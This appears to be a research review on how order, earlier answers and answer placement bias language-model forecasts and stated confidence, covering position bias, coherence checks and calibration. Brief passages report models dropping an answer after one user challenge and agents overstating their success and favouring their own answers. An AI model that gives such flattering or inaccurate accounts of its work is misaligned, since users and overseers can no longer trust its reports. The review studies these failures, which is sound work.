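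People also tend to favour options near the top of a written list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for this and four other survey biases, and none matched the human pattern on all five. Typing errors that don't affect people also changed the models' answers. It would therefore be unsafe to apply corrections from human surveys to models. Researchers disagree about whether models favour particular option labels or particular positions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the dispute and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not.

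The problem is worse for numerical scales, because a preference for certain positions biases the size of the estimate. If the options are "under 10%", "10% to 20%" and so on, a model that favours early options will give low estimates. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about a fifth of the scale's length.

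The position of the correct answer affects newer and larger models less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions, with the correct answer placed first in every question, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. The last column gives the largest gap found in any one of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish when the models reasoned step by step.

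| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap, but it made no difference for GPT-5.2 and widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues report that models with a thinking mode are nearly unaffected, although they tested only the two DeepSeek models in that mode. Examples in the prompt can make the gap much wider. With five worked examples and no reasoning, it reached 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

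Strong models often know the right answers to exam questions, so tests that use them may understate the effect of order on forecasts. But the effect was also small in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested judgments without a known answer. Listing an option first made models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often on average, and in 83% of model-question pairs the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws. The exception was gpt-5-mini, whose answers to some yes-or-no questions shifted by up to 23 points. A particular model can therefore show a large effect even when the average across recent models is small.

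### Earlier answers in the same conversation

When a model answers several questions in a row, its earlier answers become part of the prompt for the later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect by writing the first answer for the model. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, with "Yes" or "No" filled in as the model's reply, and the second whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of the conversation differ by a single token. Across 3,600 such pairs of questions, the filled-in answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 points on average in 21 of the 22 open models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The effect could be smaller in ordinary conversations, since half of the filled-in answers are ones the model might never have given.

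The direction of the effect also varied, with a first "Yes" usually making a second "Yes" more likely in some models and less likely in others. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Kang also studied, a first "Yes" raised the chance of a second in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described an opinion survey, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The questions were the same in both cases, so their meaning can't explain the reversal.

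Some carry-over would be reasonable in the survey version, because Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, and a person's answer to one question is evidence about their answer to the next. *SCBO* (2026) argues for putting related survey questions in one prompt for this reason. For example, how important religion is to someone helps to predict their view of same-sex marriage. But when a model is asked for its own forecast, the "Yes" it has just written is not new evidence about the world. If that answer was wrong, carrying it over spreads the error to the next one.

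Order can matter for models in surveys where it has no clear effect on people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether a housing survey asked about nearby or distant developments first. This reliably changed the estimated effect of distance in all four open models, but the change in people was indistinguishable from zero. The study did not directly test whether models and people differed, so the order effect in people might still be as large as the smaller effects in models.

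### The quantum question equality

Kang's audit compares models with people through the QQ equality, short for "quantum question equality", which the Clinton and Gore poll illustrates. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, the share of people who answer yes to one and no to the other should not depend on which comes first:

$$q = P(\text{answers disagree}\mid A\text{ first})-P(\text{answers disagree}\mid B\text{ first})=0$$

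In that poll, $q$ was 0.221 − 0.225 = −0.004, although both men's ratings had moved. The name comes from a model of judgment that predicts that $q$ is exactly zero. The model uses the mathematics of quantum measurement but does not require quantum processes in the brain.

The equality can hold even when order effects are large. Suppose that out of 100 people who hear question A first, 45 say yes to both questions, 33 say no to both and 22 give one yes and one no. Out of another 100 who hear B first, 52 say yes to both, 26 say no to both and 22 give one yes and one no. In the second group, seven more people say yes to both and seven fewer say no to both, but $q$ is still zero because the number who give one yes and one no is the same.

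A group can also satisfy the equality through a simple habit, without any quantum mathematics. Suppose half the respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question independently. If 50% say yes to A when it comes first and 70% say yes to B when it comes first, independent answers would differ with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Because half the people repeat themselves, only 25% of respondents give different answers to the two questions, whichever comes first. Yet each question gets 60% yes when it comes second, a shift of ten points. Human data don't fit this habit well, because it predicts larger order effects where the two questions' yes rates are further apart, and the surveys show almost no such relation.

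To test a model, Kang recorded the probability it gave each answer to the first question, then asked the second question once after each of those answers. Weighting the second answers' probabilities by those of the first gave the share of disagreements for that order. A pair of questions passed if $q$ was within 0.02 of zero, a test the Clinton and Gore poll would also pass. Five of the 18 pairs passed.

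These results are weak evidence about how the model makes judgments, because its answers were nearly always close to certain. If a model says no to both questions with near certainty in either order, the share of disagreements is about zero both times and the pair passes trivially. Three of the five passing pairs were like this and showed hardly any order effect. In another, the model gave two yeses with probability 0.39 and two noes with probability 0.61 when A came first, but always gave two noes when B came first. The order changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points, but the pair still passed because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

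Near-certainty can also produce large failures. If one answer flips when the order changes, $q$ can jump from 0 to almost 1, whereas a human population would shift by a few points. Kang used the labels "A" and "B" for the answers to 13 of the pairs, and swapping the labels changed the verdict for four of them. For one pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average was only 0.18. A useful test would need a model whose answers are spread out, and Kang recommends checking for this before interpreting any result.

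### Related questions in one call or several

Asking each question in a separate call prevents carry-over, but the answers may then contradict each other. They may, for example, break the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone, since B is true whenever both are. In Jhang's experiments on the effects of asking for several estimates, one prompt describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird he sees. The model estimates the probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck, and the probability that he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Because the club fits the description so well, a careless judge may rate the combination as more likely than truck driving alone.

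Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked separately about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and about combinations of the two. For any coherent set of answers,

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

The models' answers typically gave a positive total, as people's do. Larger models deviated less from zero, but none was fully coherent. The sum $P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$ should also be zero, and its deviations were much smaller.

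Zhu and Griffiths suggest that both results arise because answers are pulled toward 50%. In their preferred account, a judge draws $N$ samples from a coherent belief $\theta$ and combines them with a prior centred on one half, whose strength is $\beta$. The average answer is then

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, this is $0.8\theta+0.1$. Coherent beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become answers of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the total in the formula above is 0.10 instead of zero. The other sum adds two terms and subtracts two, so the extra 0.1s cancel. A rival account based on random noise fits the same data about equally well, and neither fit shows that a language model draws samples this way.

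Random variation between calls can put the probability of "A and B" above that of B, but a uniform pull toward 50% can't do so by itself because it keeps probabilities in the same order. Suppose a model's answers average 3% for the truck and 2% for the combination, and each varies by about one point from call to call. If the two are estimated in separate calls, the combination would get the higher probability about a quarter of the time, even though its average is lower.

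Jhang asked for the probabilities of four statements (A, B, both, and either) in separate calls and in a single call, using 20 profiles like that of Tomasz. Jhang measured the signed excess, $P(A\text{ and }B)-P(B)$, which should never be above zero. Separate calls raised it by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.4 at low effort and 3.3 at high effort. All four increases were statistically reliable but smaller than five points, the minimum that Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

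A higher signed excess does not necessarily mean more violations, because a model whose excess goes from −6 to −3 points obeys the rule both times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had an average excess below zero even with separate calls. It is also unclear why the single call made a difference, since it both shows the model how the statements are related and puts the model's first figures in the text from which it produces the others.

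Recent models seldom break the conjunction rule outright. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, and the worst of the five models did so in 10% of cases. But the same models wrongly ordered 28% to 33% of "dose-response" comparisons, in which a probability should move steadily in one direction as some quantity increases. Models may have learned the conjunction rule better than other rules because it is a textbook example. Passing that test alone is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

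### Consistency checks for forecasters

We can't score a forecast for 2028 yet, but we can check whether it is consistent with the same model's other forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks, with a separate query for each question. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. For conditional forecasts, $P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$ should equal $P(A\text{ and }B)$.

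To put all the violations on one scale, they treated the forecasts as prices at which others could bet. If a model gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, someone can sell a $1 bet on each for $1.10 in total and will have to pay out exactly $1. Paleka and colleagues use a version of this idea in which the market follows a logarithmic scoring rule. For an event with probability $p$ and an opposite with probability $r$, the guaranteed profit is

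$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)r}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a $V$ of about 0.01, the study's threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but their $V$ is 0.057, because the same gap raises $V$ more near 0 or 1. On questions from prediction platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached the threshold on 58% of the opposites and 56% of the rewordings.

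Consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation depended on the check. Violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may simply be better at both tasks, and a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the checks for opposites and rewordings by answering 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did better on those checks but did not reliably improve on others or become more accurate.

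Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked whole sets of forecasts for coherence at once instead of testing one rule of probability at a time. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, when the sum is 0.7833. A bettor could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range and make a certain profit. The largest certain profit per dollar staked varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.2 to 20 cents. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, but Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

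### What randomizing the order fixes

Order effects have several components, and randomizing removes only some of them. Write the answer to question $i$ in order $o$ as

$$x_{i,o}=m_i+b_o+d_{i,o}+e$$

where $m_i$ is the model's average answer over all orders, $b_o$ is a shift that the order causes in every question, $d_{i,o}$ is a further shift peculiar to that question, and $e$ is random variation between calls. If an evaluator picks one order at random for each question, the shifts tend to cancel in the average over many questions, but every single answer still contains them. If the evaluator asks each question equally often in every order, they cancel for each question as well.

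*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows that option order can change individual answers while barely affecting the overall rate. The researchers moved the options of each question through three positions and recorded whether the model chose "unknown" instead of a substantive answer. Using one fixed arrangement misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the positions changed. An evaluator who reports an average could therefore ignore an effect that matters to someone who relies on a single answer.

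Four answer options have only 24 possible orders, so it is practical to try them all, though four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. A list of ten questions has over three million orders, so it is more practical to ask each question in a separate call or use a random sample of orders. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) randomized the order of a media survey that Gemini answered in one call while playing over a thousand invented people. The average error against the real survey fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but most of the error was unrelated to order, and the model still overestimated and underestimated the same things.

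Averaging over orders can also suggest an opinion that the model never expressed. The average of GPT-3.5's answers about its politics would suggest an even split between conservatives and liberals, although the model almost always picked the last option. The answers for each order are therefore worth keeping. An average of 50% is a stable estimate if the model gives 49% in one order and 51% in the other, but if it gives 10% and 90%, the average shows little more than that the order determined the answer.

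Averaging also does not make related forecasts agree. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models the same questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. Each model received records, such as a news source's past reports, and gave the probability of a claim both directly and in parts. Suppose a model assigns a 0.7 probability to the source being careful, and gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.4 if it is not. The parts imply 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, so a direct answer of 0.80 would be inconsistent, with a gap of 0.29 on the log-odds scale.

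GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26. After Potash removed the variation between wordings, the typical remaining gap was 0.11 for GLM, which could be chance, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several replies would therefore help much more with GLM than with Gemini, whose replies would mostly repeat the same contradictions.

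Such a gap is still useful because it can reveal a doubtful forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as those with a gap below 0.1. But the gap doesn't show which figure to trust. When the two figures disagreed strongly, the one built from parts was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5.

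## Asking for confidence before or after the answer

Order also matters when a user asks a model for both an answer and its confidence. Confidence requested before the answer is the probability that the model will get the question right, while confidence requested afterwards is the probability that the particular answer it gave is right, so the correct replies can differ.

### What the model knows at each point

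Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two quantities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning and $\hat y$ its answer, and let $c$ equal 1 if the answer is correct. Before answering, the model should report

$$p_{\text{question}}=P(c=1\mid x)$$

where the probability covers all the replies it might go on to give. Afterwards, it should report

$$p_{\text{answer}}=P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat y)$$

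Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 60% of calls. In half the calls, it substitutes its result back into the equation and the result passes the check. Those answers are right 90% of the time. In the other half, the result fails the check and the model guesses, and is right 30% of the time. The correct confidence is 0.6 before the answer and either 0.9 or 0.3 after it, depending on the check. The later figures average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the earlier one.

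Both sets of figures have a calibration error of zero, but the Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15 because the later figures separate good answers from bad ones. After seeing the answer, an ideal judge would therefore have the same average confidence and an expected Brier score at least as good as before. If a model's average confidence rises after it answers, at least one of its two estimates is wrong.

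One of Finlay and colleagues' examples shows how attempting a problem can give a model new information about whether it will succeed. The problem said that 196 people had flu after two rounds of infection and asked how many people each person infected per round (the correct answer is 13). The model first gave itself an 80% chance of solving it. It then set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 when the answer had to be a whole number, answered 14, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

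### Conflicting results

In some experiments, asking for confidence first worked better. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed three models ten multiple-choice science questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly. The researchers collected the answers with a separate prompt and called this method *Answer-Free Confidence Estimation* (AFCE). The closest comparison is a quiz format, in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. Both formats ask for a count, so they differ mainly in whether the model had already answered.

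Other experiments favour asking afterwards. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) asked for a confidence percentage before and after each answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) reported a similar test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both papers also measured *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one.

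The table shows calibration error. The AFCE figures are each model's average over nine question sets, the July paper's figures are averages over five open models, and the October paper's figures are for single models.

| Study | Model | Questions | Error before | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Science | 0.13 | 0.18 | – | – |
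| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Science | 0.14 | 0.39 | – | – |
| | Llama-3-70B | Science | 0.14 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Kale, July | Five open models | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| | | Maths | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kale, October | GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | | Logic | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
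| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | | Logic | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Xu and colleagues also compared AFCE with the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence together for each question. AFCE cut the error by 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet, according to the results for individual question sets. (Their text gives the 58% as GPT-4o's, apparently because two columns of averages were swapped.) GPT-4o answered about a third of 100 obscure factual questions correctly. It predicted 78% success after answering them, but only 25% when it had not answered.

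Kale's July paper also covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but adds little independent evidence about them. The two papers describe different question sets, yet 22 of their 24 calibration and AUROC figures for these models agree after rounding. The important exception is on logic puzzles, where Claude's calibration error after answering is 0.27 in the July paper, better than before answering, but 0.47 in the October paper, clearly worse than before. The October value is more credible because that paper also reports a worse Brier score for Claude on the puzzles after answering, and both papers report a drop in its AUROC.

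In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks such as fixing software. They asked for the chance of success before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the differences were not always significant.

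### What could explain the conflict

Difficulty explains some of the variation within the AFCE results. Asking first mainly lowered confidence, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. When Llama-3-70B did not answer first, its error on expert chemistry fell from 0.47 to 0.22, but its error on college biology, where it got about 90% right, rose from 0.05 to 0.17. However, each of Kale's July question sets was balanced so that the models got between 35% and 65% right, so the questions were not especially easy. AFCE had some of its largest gains in that range. On college chemistry, where Claude 3 Sonnet got just over half right, its error fell from 0.39 to 0.09 when it did not answer first.

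The age of the models doesn't explain the conflict either. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024, including Llama-3-70B. Kale's open models include the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which was better calibrated on all three kinds of question when it gave its confidence after answering.

The choice of measure matters more. A count out of ten can't show whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always predicted its average score would look well calibrated, like the forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning. AFCE's success therefore shows that leaving out the answers brought overall confidence closer to the truth, but not that the model judged individual questions better, which is where seeing an answer should help most. The choice of measure can't fully explain why the studies disagree, though, because they also disagree about calibration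 error.

Another possible cause is how much the model learned by answering. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which adds little evidence about whether the model was right. Kale's models worked through each problem first, and the largest gain in the table fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't tell which maths problems it would solve before trying them, with an AUROC of 0.50, but reached 0.79 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues' agents are a counterexample, since they had a full record of their work to review but tended to do worse after the work than before it. A model may need to review its work critically to benefit from it, as the best-calibrated estimates in that study came from a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs.

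The studies also differed in where the answers appeared: in the quiz format they were part of the model's own reply, while Kale's October prompt copied the answer into a new request, under the words "Your answer". Neither study deliberately varied the placement, but other work suggests that it makes a large difference.

### The model's own answer

Chat models receive a conversation as text, with markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each multiple-choice question, so the model often rated an answer it would not have chosen.

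Six open models gave an answer 18 percentage points more confidence on average when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B, and was 11 points for GPT-5.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. They point out that simple deference to the user would have had the opposite effect. A model can still defer when the user expresses doubt, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it abandoned its T-shirt price after a single challenge. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, the user only supplied an answer.

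The experiment changed the wording along with the turn. The question referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's, so some of the effect may come from the word "your". The improvement in calibration may also depend on rating all four options. Only one is correct, so anything that lowers confidence in all four will help an overconfident model. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it prefers, which is right far more often, so the same reduction could make it underconfident. But moving the answer to the user's turn also helped on questions without listed options, where it cut the calibration error by 0.15 on average.

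In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) varied the answer but kept it in the assistant's turn. Their five small open models normally wrote a guess followed by a probability, but in this test the researchers filled in the guess and the model wrote only the probability. Filling in the model's own guess again changed its confidence by at most 0.022. This is expected because the text is the model's only evidence that a guess is its own.

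Confidence depended little on whether the filled-in answer was right. Models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and rated it higher in just 32% of pairs. Rewriting a correct answer in its standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much as replacing a wrong answer with a right one. When a model had got the question wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Models did give absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.18 for the answer to a different question.

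The 0.044 preference for a model's own wrong answer is much smaller than the 18 points that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got by moving an answer between turns. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ownership bias comes mostly from where the answer appears and how the prompt describes it. If so, a user can reduce the bias without retraining the model by copying the answer into a new call and asking about it as a proposed answer. This might also explain why confidence stated after answering did better in Kale's October test than in the quiz format.

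### Commitment and correctness

A model's confidence rating may also reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it rated its confidence.

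Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

This gap alone doesn't show that confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model shows every answer that it rates above 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if it rates only how likely each answer is to be correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In four models that did no long reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness, with a median of 0.49. A simple classifier trained on Gemma 4's hidden states just after the answer also predicted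 the later choice better than correctness, with AUROCs of 0.94 and about 0.66.

But a consistent misjudgement could also produce these results. Suppose a model overestimates how good it is at geography. It will state high confidence in its geography answers and choose to show them, though neither tendency makes them more accurate. Its confidence would still express a belief about correctness, though a mistaken one. Kumaran's analysis rules out extra *accurate* evidence as the remainder, but it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a mere readiness to commit. Either way, high confidence is a better sign that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

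Kim and Kang's main experiment is a reason for caution about any such contrast with token probabilities. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the prompt changed the difference in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which was better calibrated. In a multiple-choice format, however, the prompt had much less effect on how well token probabilities ranked the answers. Kumaran's main comparison used multiple-choice questions and a ranking measure, so the choice of prompt should affect it less. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt used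 to measure each kind of confidence, along with a ranking measure such as AUROC.

### Anchoring on an answer or learning from it

An answer already in the text could raise a model's confidence by more than the answer's value as evidence justifies. Such an answer is more like an anchor when it is a number and the user then asks how likely the truth is to lie within a fixed distance of it. An answer such as "Canberra" is not an anchor in the usual sense, because it isn't a number.

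The multiple-choice experiment is fairly direct evidence that it does. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a coherent judge's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. The models tended to endorse whatever answer they were shown, and more strongly when it appeared to be their own.

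A fuller experiment would use questions to which a model gives different answers in different calls. For each question, the researcher would ask for confidence before any answer, $c_0$. Then, in fresh calls, the researcher would supply each answer $a$ that the model sometimes gives and record the confidence in it, $c_a$. If the model gives answer $a$ in a share $w_a$ of calls, the average rise in confidence caused by having an answer is

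$$L=\sum_a w_a c_a-c_0$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of calls and the same wrong answer in the other 40%, and its confidence before answering is 0.6. If it uses its answer as information, its confidence afterwards might be 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.225 when it is wrong. The average is 0.6, so $L$ is zero. If its confidence afterwards is instead 0.95 and 0.80, the average is 0.89 and $L$ is 0.29. In this second case, having either answer raises the model's confidence, and the answer hardly helps it tell right from wrong.

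A positive $L$ could also mean that the first estimate was too low, so the researcher should compare $c_0$ with the actual success rate. Supplying each answer in both turns, with identical wording, would isolate the effect of ownership. Running the test with and without the model's reasoning would show whether any rise comes from evidence in the reasoning or from the presence of the answer. In longer conversations, *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly fixes the model's first answer and changes only the user's next message. One version of the message challenges the answer without offering an alternative, and another repeats the answer and calls it correct.

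### Training a model to give both estimates

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each maths problem, the model writes 32 responses, and a program checks the answers. The target for the first estimate is the share $\hat p$ of the 32 that are correct, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is correct. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as the two estimates in response $i$, the reward is

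$$R_i=c_i+f_i+\bigl[1-(a_i-\hat p)^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(b_i-c_i)^2\bigr]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f_i$ is 1 for a response in the right format. If 20 of the 32 answers are correct, the first estimate should be 0.625 in every response, while the second should be close to 1 in the 20 correct responses and close to 0 in the others.

The algorithm learns by comparing responses to the same problem. The first estimates for one problem tend to be similar, so their rewards differ too little to have much effect alongside the other rewards. When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the first estimates collapsed to a handful of values. So they began by rewarding only the first estimate and the format, for 400 of 500 training steps in a model with 7 billion parameters and for 100 steps in one with 30 billion.

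With CALIBER, the smaller model's calibration error on new maths problems was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asks for confidence once. The larger model's was 0.022, compared with 0.023 for a method that asks only beforehand, but CALIBER's AUROC was 0.80 and that method's was 0.51. CALIBER's scores cover only the estimate made after answering. The published averages imply that the larger model's first estimate was much worse. On the maths problems, its confidence averaged about 93% before answering and 83% afterwards, and 82% of its answers were correct. On a set of obscure factual questions, its confidence averaged 88% before answering and 45% afterwards, and only 5% of its answers were correct.

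The researchers swapped the targets to test whether they mattered. This made little difference to the smaller model on maths, but it raised the calibration error of both models on all three sets of other questions. For the larger model on trivia, the error was 0.256 with swapped targets and 0.111 with matched ones. Most of the harm is probably to the second estimate. A single result is a noisy target for the first estimate, but the estimate that minimises expected squared error is still the chance of solving the problem. Training the second estimate on the group's success rate teaches the model to ignore what it learned while answering. In the earlier example, it would learn to give 0.6 whether or not its check had worked.

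Kale's July paper leaves the model unchanged and trains a small predictor on the model's hidden states from before it answers. This predictor learns to match the confidence that a second predictor derives from the hidden states after the answer. On factual questions, the first predictor's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the pre-answer states without this matching and 0.76 for one that used the post-answer states. The first predictor worked on new question sets of the same kind but not reliably on other kinds, such as maths after training on facts.

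Such a predictor is useful when answers are expensive, since asking for confidence after the answer cost 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as asking before it in Kale's tests. An estimate made beforehand can help decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. The later estimate is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a particular answer, and it should preferably come from a fresh call that presents the answer as a proposal to check. Statistical recalibration can correct general overconfidence in either estimate, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave both the same confidence.

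## How often stated ranges contain the truth

Models are also overconfident when they give a range instead of an answer and a confidence. In tests on exam questions, order-of-magnitude puzzles and news forecasts, their 90% ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether models widen their ranges when asked for more certainty, and about why the ranges miss so often.

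### Exam and finance questions

Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini for ranges at five confidence levels between 60% and 95%. The prompt explained what the level meant for each bound and told the model to give wider ranges when it was less sure. The questions came from FinQA (calculations about company finances), medical exams, and MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions). The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the true value at each level.

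| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, direct answer | 17.0 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Finance, step by step | 19.8 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| Medicine, direct answer | 60.4 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Medicine, step by step | 66.9 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| General, direct answer | 68.9 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| General, step by step | 81.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 79.6 |

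The requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the truth. On general questions with step-by-step reasoning, about 80% of the ranges contained it whether the prompt asked for 60% or 95%. The ranges were therefore too wide at the 60% level and too narrow at the 95% level, and a researcher who had tested only the 60% level would have called the model underconfident. GPT-3.5-Turbo was just as insensitive to the requested level. On average, its ranges contained the truth for 6% of finance questions, 48% of medical questions and 59% of general questions.

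Bahaj and colleagues also report that the length of the ranges had practically no correlation with the requested confidence level. If they used the raw lengths, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the ranges didn't widen, because the answers differ enormously in size. A range of 2 million to 3 million is five million times as long as one of 0.1 to 0.3. With differences that large, the correlation would barely change even if every range doubled in length when a higher level was requested. The flat coverage is more convincing, though coverage could also stay flat if the ranges widened but the missed values lay far outside them.

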